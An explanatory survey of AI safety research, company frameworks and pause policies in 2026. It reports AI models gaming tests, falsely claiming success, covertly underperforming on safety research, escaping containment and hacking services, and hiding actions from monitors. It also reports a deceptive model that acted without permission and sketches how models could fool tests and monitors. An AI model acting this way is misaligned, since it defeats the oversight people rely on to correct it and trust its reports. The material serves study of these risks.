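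The preference task is the closest of the three to real alignment work, because reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on a reward model that predicts preferences well. It also had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that this kind of training would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They presented their improvements as proofs of concept and didn't recommend using them in practice.

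Their experiment differed from the real problem in ways that may have made the results too optimistic. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so when people train it, it could learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the correct one. The large models in the experiment, however, had never learned to imitate small models, and the larger they were, the less they copied their supervisor's mistakes. They had also been trained on a great deal of human writing before the experiment, probably including examples of the tasks done well. A superhuman system may have to use knowledge no person has written down.

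Burns and colleagues could calculate the PGR only because they had the correct answers, which nobody would have for a task beyond human judgement. They also measured only accuracy, and no model in the experiment was trying to mislead its supervisor. Kahn later described the work as getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, which overstates it, because the weaker model only supplied training labels.

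Later theoretical work suggests that the supervisor is a main source of the limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on the strong model's errors. The bounds imply that the weak model must itself generalise well and that its confidence must roughly match its accuracy. They also imply that training the strong model for too long on weak labels harms it, because it starts to learn the mistakes in them. For superintelligence, the weak supervisors would be people, whose judgement is hard to improve by much.

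### Automated alignment research

Work on building an AI alignment researcher continued after the team that proposed it had disbanded. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built such researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to reduce ten known failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

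Five AI researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read the literature and other researchers' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any outcome. After an automated monitor approved the code, the researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on several benchmarks, and the researcher tried again.

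Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's performance and a perfect result. They combined the results across benchmarks using a geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is about 42%, but the geometric mean is about 26%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

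The AI researchers made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied their selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five AI researchers for the full 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, not counting the chips that trained the small models, while eight hours of one human researcher's time cost $1,200.

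But the comparison favours the AI researchers in several ways, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing how they scored, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so the AI researchers had little to beat. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, AI searches through many methods, and people refine the promising ones.

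A smaller experiment is closer to what superintelligence would require, because the AI researcher was slightly weaker than the model it worked on. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the researcher and the model it worked on were almost equal in ability, at 156 and 158 points on a general capability index, and the early version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the model's score on this kind of audit, so the 65% may overstate how well the method works.

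All of this concerns failures that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue that the decisive parts of alignment research lack such measures. One example is deciding how much a model's honesty in a test reveals about its honesty elsewhere. No benchmark settles this, and people may misjudge it systematically. An AI trained to produce research that wins human approval would tend to make mistakes that reviewers don't notice, since training would have removed the ones they do.

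Bowkis and colleagues point to errors that AI models already make on hard tasks. When given impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors fairly easily today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get harder as AI researchers take on work that is more difficult to check.

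They also warn that correct findings can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own objective. An honest model passes all ten of a developer's tests, and a deceptive one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, a deceptive model passes all ten about once in a thousand tries, so a model that passes them all has only about a 0.02% chance of being deceptive. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false, in which case a deceptive model passes every test. The chance that a model that passes all ten is deceptive is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. Hidden dependencies like this are more likely when the research is done by AIs that share training data and methods.

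An AI that does research can also mislead people by reporting obstacles that don't exist. In August 2026, OpenAI staff noticed GPT-6 Astra doing this, and abandoning workable solutions, when they asked it to do safety research. To test this, OpenAI changed only the names, comments and documentation in identical code, so that a task looked like either safety research or work on capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden checklist items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

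OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was holding back strategically, and its simplest explanation was that Astra was too cautious. The gap grew by half when the researchers told Astra to be careful, and it nearly disappeared when they left out every attempt in which Astra's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Whatever the cause, a researcher who trusted Astra's reports could have concluded that a good safety method didn't work.

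In part of the investigation, OpenAI's researchers took the changes that one training dataset had made to the model's weights and subtracted them from the finished Astra. The gap between safety research and other work disappeared. This connects the behaviour to a particular stage of training, which behavioural tests alone could not have done. It doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because further experiments failed to show that the dataset could have produced it alone. It also doesn't reveal a model's intentions, which the understanding argument in a safety case would need.

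### Assessments in late 2026

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave three public lectures on the risk of AI taking control from people. He called the available fixes "promising but partial" and said that developers may need to slow down or stop. The lectures appear in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, with an introduction by the podcast host Rob Wiblin. According to Wiblin's summary, penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and nobody can yet rely on any of the fixes. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

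His position is compatible with a less alarming view of existing models. A year earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. Good behaviour in today's models is evidence only of how well the methods work at today's level of capability.

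Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reported him as saying that the field doesn't know how to build it safely. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and sees centralised control of AI as the biggest danger. His objection doesn't include a method for making a superintelligence safe.

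### Whether safety research needs stronger models

In 2024, Altman and Greg Brockman responded to Leike's criticism by saying they wanted safety research to have "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe.

Later events give this view some support. GPT-5.6 Sol did not show the problem that OpenAI found in Astra, so nobody could have studied it in the older model. Stronger models also give researchers new tools. Chen and colleagues needed an AI that could read papers, write code and run experiments for two days, which no model could do when the Superalignment team began. That team's plan also required a roughly human-level AI to finish the work.

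Opponents of this approach reply that experience with weaker systems may not carry over to the first one able to defeat its overseers. A misaligned system that can't escape or resist correction will often reveal its misalignment, and people can then retrain it. A misaligned system that could do either, and could recognise a test, would have a reason to behave well until the test was over, so passing the test would be much weaker evidence that it was safe.

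Bowkis and colleagues add that alignment lacks the safe trial and error that other sciences depend on. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and the mistake did little damage before experiments and then the theory of relativity corrected it. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is aligned, a company may deploy it before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues write that researchers can currently test their solutions reliably only on models weaker than humans, where misalignment is often easy to see.

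Those who want to learn step by step can make a good case from an assumption that Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. Under this assumption, general capabilities won't make large sudden jumps as long as compute and research effort grow gradually. The first system that could defeat its overseers would then be only a little stronger than the last one that couldn't. Developers would have tested their methods on that earlier system and could use it to help supervise the new one. Their methods would need to work only for the next few steps, not on an arbitrarily powerful superintelligence. Each step would also give them a chance to discover that an assumption was wrong.

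The best reply from the other side is that gradual progress, even if it happens, is not enough. A river can rise at a steady centimetre an hour and still flood a town suddenly when it reaches the top of the wall. A small increase in capability could likewise be the one that makes escape possible. Bowkis and colleagues describe how a whole body of evidence could become unreliable at once. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, this would affect every study that assumed models couldn't do so. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee enough time either. Shah and colleagues assume that progress is gradual relative to compute and research effort, not calendar time, and they accept that AI doing AI research could make the steps follow each other very quickly.

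The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether clear warnings will come before a system can defeat its overseers, and whether developers will have time to act on them. The events of 2026 partly support both sides. People were able to investigate and respond after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI caught Astra's poor work on safety research. But OpenAI's staff noticed the problem because projects weren't moving forward. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reported that in most of the sessions where Astra underperformed, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so and the company's monitors raised no alarm. He also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks a surprise like this shows that developers don't know what is going on inside their models and should back off.

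Researchers can study part of the problem with existing models by making the supervisor weaker. Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest existing models. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts tasks that only experts can judge, so that experts can check afterwards whether an oversight method worked. They would also test AI researchers on finished scientific projects whose results the models haven't seen. All of these experiments would still be possible during a pause in building stronger models. But none of them can include a model able to defeat the people who are actually in charge of it, and a safety case for superintelligence would have to cover such a model.

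## Companies' promises to stop until safeguards exist

Nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for a superintelligence, so developers have to decide how far to go without one. Several have written safety frameworks, in which they promise to hold a model back until they have safeguards to match its abilities.

### How a safety framework works

A typical framework has four steps:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as carrying out cyberattacks without human help, and describes the level at which it would become a serious threat.
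2. It tests its models for that capability.
3. If a model reaches the level, the company must put certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or, at higher levels, before it continues developing it.
4. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company stops.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three companies' safety policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, tests of a model's capabilities should bring out everything it can do, and companies typically run them during training as well as before and after release. A company that tested only finished models would learn too late that it should have stopped training.

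A framework is also an exemption, because a model below every threshold can go ahead under the company's ordinary controls. The thresholds usually concern particular skills, unlike the general threshold in OpenAI's 2023 proposal. But the company sets the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the framework. Laws in California and the European Union now cover parts of these frameworks, although OpenAI (2026) says some of its practices go beyond what the law requires.

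### Anthropic's promise and its revision

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. The promise came close to the claim that safety must come first, because it covered training as well as release.

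The policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Under this version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The policy now separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's own commitments rely on published safety plans and risk reports, with provisions for outside experts to review the reports. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised the policy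 four more times by July, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included that appendix.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy voluntary and wrote that more than two years of use had shown its benefits and shortcomings. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the announcement, reports that the capability thresholds had turned out to be blurrier than Anthropic expected, that regulation was moving slowly, and that a company had almost no chance of meeting the requirements of the highest safety levels alone.

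What a pause achieves depends on the company's lead. Suppose the safeguards for a new model will take six months. If the nearest rival is a year behind, Anthropic can stop, finish the safeguards and still be six months ahead. If the rival is one month behind and doesn't stop, it will have an equally capable model five months before Anthropic's safeguards are ready. The pause would then change who builds the dangerous model first, and the rival may be less careful.

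However, every company in a close race can make the same argument. If two developers a month apart both follow this policy, neither will stop, even if each would gladly stop if the other did. The promise then lapses when competition is most intense and companies are most tempted to cut corners.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the rewrite with some enthusiasm. Its author argues that the old policy had perverse effects that could grow as AI became more capable, but doesn't think either version could keep risks low on a voluntary basis. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter explained that such policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation. The commenter now considered that extremely unlikely and saw the new version as relying on transparency instead. However, GovAI notes that company frameworks have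 served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was abandoning its experiment in voluntary self-government, though it had technically reserved the right to do so. The copy on LessWrong quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, calling the policy empty and saying he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in it. Another critic argued in the LessWrong discussion that the old policy had never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because the condition that mattered most was whether the company's leaders thought pausing was a good idea.

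The rewrite supports that last criticism. Anthropic could remove the promise by editing its own document, so a pause depended on its leaders still wanting one when the time came. Publishing the promise made it harder to abandon quietly, though. News outlets covered the change within days, and Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* described it as weakening one of the company's cornerstone safety pledges.

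### OpenAI's framework and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. Under the current version, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At a Critical threshold, it must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to check the situation rigorously first.

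A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

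On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that label. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In assessments led by human experts, Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system.

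The company judged its safeguards sufficient for release and began rolling Astra out on 3 September, as AFP reported. It first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

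OpenAI's own figures show progress and some remaining risk. In tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds separate detectors because some requests still get past the model's own refusals. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra in none. However, OpenAI modelled this test on the Hugging Face attack, so good results are weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

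OpenAI had adequate safeguards in place before it released Astra, if its assessment of them was right, but not throughout the model's development. A test can detect only an ability that a model already has, so Astra had its cyber skills for at least a few days before OpenAI tightened the controls. Twelve days after the tests, many research jobs involving Astra were still on hold because they didn't meet the new requirements. OpenAI could fairly say that it acted as soon as it knew, but the framework allowed it to add safeguards to a model that might already be Critical. Anthropic's original policy would have required them before the model reached that level.

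### The pauses of July to November 2026

OpenAI held back models or training several times in 2026, for different reasons.

| When the hold began | What OpenAI held back | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Internal access to a model trained for very long tasks | Limited access returned after new tests and monitoring |
| July, after the Hugging Face incident | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Jobs resumed case by case under new controls |
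| After the same incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training resumed after two weeks |
| After the same incident | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Training restarted on 28 August |
| 7 August | Work with Astra below the new security standard | Jobs could resume once they met the standard |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |
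| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the release |

A long-running model revealed a weakness in step two of a framework. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI discovered these failures only because its staff were using the model.

The Hugging Face incident showed that the threshold for OpenAI's strictest rules could be in the wrong place. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services during the test. OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical at that time, so the framework's strictest development rules did not apply to the models involved. The company believes the safeguards it used for customers would have prevented the attack, but it wasn't using them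 in that test.

OpenAI then lowered the capability threshold for some of its safeguards. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it now required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

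The new requirements did not prevent another escape. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

During that 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found and reported that no route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October.

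A day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

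GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models in the September pause. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Altman called the decision not to release it part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to cancel the release. The company still hoped to train later GPT-6 models from the same base.

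In November OpenAI set out its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. IT之家 reported that OpenAI's training environments for frontier models will have no live internet connection, and that a central control system can stop further output from research jobs within 35 seconds of a command. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. It said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that cites TechCrunch.

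### Safety cases as a condition for training

In late September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Safety cases normally concern deployment, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes them, but OpenAI would use them earlier, during training. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

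To justify continuing a run, a developer following the guidelines would need evidence about three kinds of safeguard:

- **Alignment training.** The developer should show that training doesn't reward cheating. AI agents and people would check the training data, and the programs that score the model would penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The developer should also track whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and set a level at which this would block further progress. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's chain of thought.
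- **Containment.** The developer should show that the model can't get out. Partly trained versions of the model would attack the test environment, the research systems around it and every service it could reach, so that the developer can repair any gaps.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically before it causes harm. The developer should keep records that nobody can alter afterwards, including the agents themselves.

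The containment tests also rely on gradual progress, because testing a partly trained model can show only that containment holds against its present abilities. The developer would have to repeat the tests often enough to argue that containment will also hold against the next, slightly stronger model.

The guidelines on monitoring face a different difficulty, which is false alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions, ten of which are harmful. A monitor that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless actions would raise about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. If every alarm stopped the run, training would hardly advance, so developers need further checks to sort the alarms. Those checks can also be wrong, especially if a model has information about how they work.

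OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. To work as a condition for training, safety cases would also need a standard for how much evidence is enough and someone with the power to refuse permission. OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, a list of the company's safety publications, describes the document as initial guidelines, and OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practices. IT之家 reported that by November OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process and required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, even though this would slow its releases.

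### Voluntary promises under competition

The 2026 pauses are evidence that a company will give up some speed for safety. OpenAI had said it would slow or stop work on systems it could not safeguard, and it presented its summer pause as keeping that commitment. The new security measures caused high costs and long delays. Monitoring alone adds a 20% overhead, so a developer that spends $500 million on running models during training and testing would spend another $100 million on monitoring them. A rival that skipped monitoring could put that money into research.

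But OpenAI's two general pauses in training both followed security incidents, and one lasted two weeks and the other 11 days. They show that OpenAI could stop briefly to repair its security, but not that it would stop for a year if an alignment problem took that long to solve. Of the company's holds on training, only the August restrictions on Astra clearly came from testing a model against a threshold. Even then, OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough to continue.

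Anthropic's decision to drop its promise is the best available evidence of how companies would handle a longer pause. The company had concluded that it couldn't meet the highest safety requirements alone, and it changed the policy before those requirements forced it to stop. Voluntary thresholds are therefore hard to rely on when people need them most, which is when safeguards will take a long time and a rival is close behind.

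OpenAI's leaders now make a similar argument for common rules. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. They also wanted to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and to let society adjust the limits as safety methods improve. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. This goes further than the 2023 post. InfoCom reported that they left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

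Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Common thresholds would need a measure that works across companies, and OpenAI suggested starting with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of those probabilities)

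If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. This is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods that produce a better model with the same number of calculations. But Pachocki acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning a cyberattack without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI has published its own models' progress on this measure, but the values come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

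## The 2025 statement calling for a ban until safety is agreed

A company's promise to stop binds only that company. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban covering every developer, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. In the one-sentence text of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, signatories ask for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and set two exit conditions, both of which must hold before the ban ends:

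- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

In a March 2023 letter, the institute asked developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The 2025 statement does not set a capability threshold or a minimum duration for the ban.

### Tools, superintelligence and the space between

A context note above the statement says that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". It separately describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a looser definition, with "most" in place of "essentially all". A system that significantly outperformed all humans on 60% of cognitive tasks would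 meet the press release's definition but not the note's.

Neither version includes a test, a compute figure or a company size. The exemption for weaker systems is only implied, because the signatories praise tools and ask for no rules on them. Neither version mentions systems between the two groups, such as one that matches human experts in most professions. At least one supporter wanted the ban to cover human-level AI too, since faster hardware or many parallel copies might be enough to turn it into superintelligence.

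### Who signed and why

The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures that autumn, and PauseAI's *Don't Let AI Companies Gamble With Our Future* later reported more than 110,000. Most signatories are not AI scientists, so the total does not measure expert opinion.

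The signatories gave different reasons for the ban, which imply different conditions for lifting it. Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bengio set a much higher standard than Russell, wanting scientists to work out first how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence completely unnecessary because controllable tools could deliver AI's benefits. Someone who agrees with Harari has little reason to lift the ban even if the safety problem is solved.

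In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne explained why he signed the statement. He compared superintelligence with the first nuclear test in 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. By contrast, Browne wrote, AI scientists today report that no technical means of controlling a superintelligence is in sight. He also argued that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that can't copy itself or resist being shut down, and that a system able to do both would threaten every state's sovereignty. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then gather other countries behind a global ban.

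The 1945 test is an awkward model for the statement, though, because a small group of insiders judged the risk in secret, without asking the public.

### What the polls can show

The institute published a poll with the statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and gave a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) highlighted three results:

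- 64% said that developers should either wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe and controllable or never build it.
- 5% supported developing it as quickly as possible, which the institute called the status quo.
- 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 12% opposed strong regulation.

The 64% combines two groups. In Bryson Gillette's full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% of respondents said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The remaining 34% or so wanted to wait for safety, which is the statement's position. The press release nevertheless described the whole 64% as wanting development to wait for scientific agreement.

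The 5% is also open to dispute. Another 11% or so wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, which arguably describes the status quo better. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the 5% to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His 95% includes that 11%, along with people who were ambivalent or unsure.

Respondents could support several approaches to regulation at once. "Regulation like software" came third overall, ahead of an immediate pause, so the 73% doesn't mean people preferred heavy regulation to everything else.

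Bryson Gillette also reported that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Of those with high knowledge scores, 72% wanted to wait before building superhuman AI or never build it, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But respondents earned points for recognising that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. The score therefore partly measures how alarming people find AI, so its link with caution is unsurprising.

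A sponsor's poll can still be informative. This one had a reasonably large sample, and respondents read both that supporters expect enormous benefits and that critics fear extreme risks. But the sponsor chooses the questions and the headline, and the margin of error doesn't account for the effect of this. Polls by other organisations in 2026 help show how much those choices matter.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. The university also asked about the pace of development, and the Arabic-language news site El Balad gave the results in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The same month, Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 adults, which The Blaze summarised in *Poll* (2026). *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from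 the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, is useful because it paired a ban with different alternatives.

| Poll | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI | Never 30%; only once safe, about 34%; normal business or as fast as possible, 16% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Powerful AI systems | Pause to assess safety 30%; slow down 47%; same pace 14%; faster 5% |
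| Politico, September 2026 | AI development | Pause 48%; continue 31%; don't know 22% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on more powerful systems, or mandatory standards | Ban 21%; standards 66% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban, or no regulation | Ban 63%; no regulation 17% |

The independent polls confirm that few Americans want AI to go faster, but support for a halt is less firm. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an option, more people chose it than chose a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. But these questions were about AI in general, and someone who wants ordinary AI slowed down can still want superintelligence put on hold. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

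### Who would declare a consensus

The institute names no body that would decide when scientists agree. Tegmark gave a partial answer in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate with Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan. Tegmark proposed an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that approves medicines. A company would measure the harms and benefits of its system, and independent experts with no money at stake would decide whether to approve it.

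An agency can reach a decision by a set date, which scientists in general can't. But its approval wouldn't amount to broad scientific consensus, because a panel of 12 could approve a system that most of the field considers dangerous. Governments would also have to choose the panel, and many of the people who know the most advanced systems best work for the companies that would be applying for approval.

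The statement requires the experts to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, not just that it could be, so they would need evidence about the specific project. A sound method isn't enough if the company using it cuts corners or loses control of the model's weights. The natural way to present such evidence is in a safety case, but nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one for a superintelligence.

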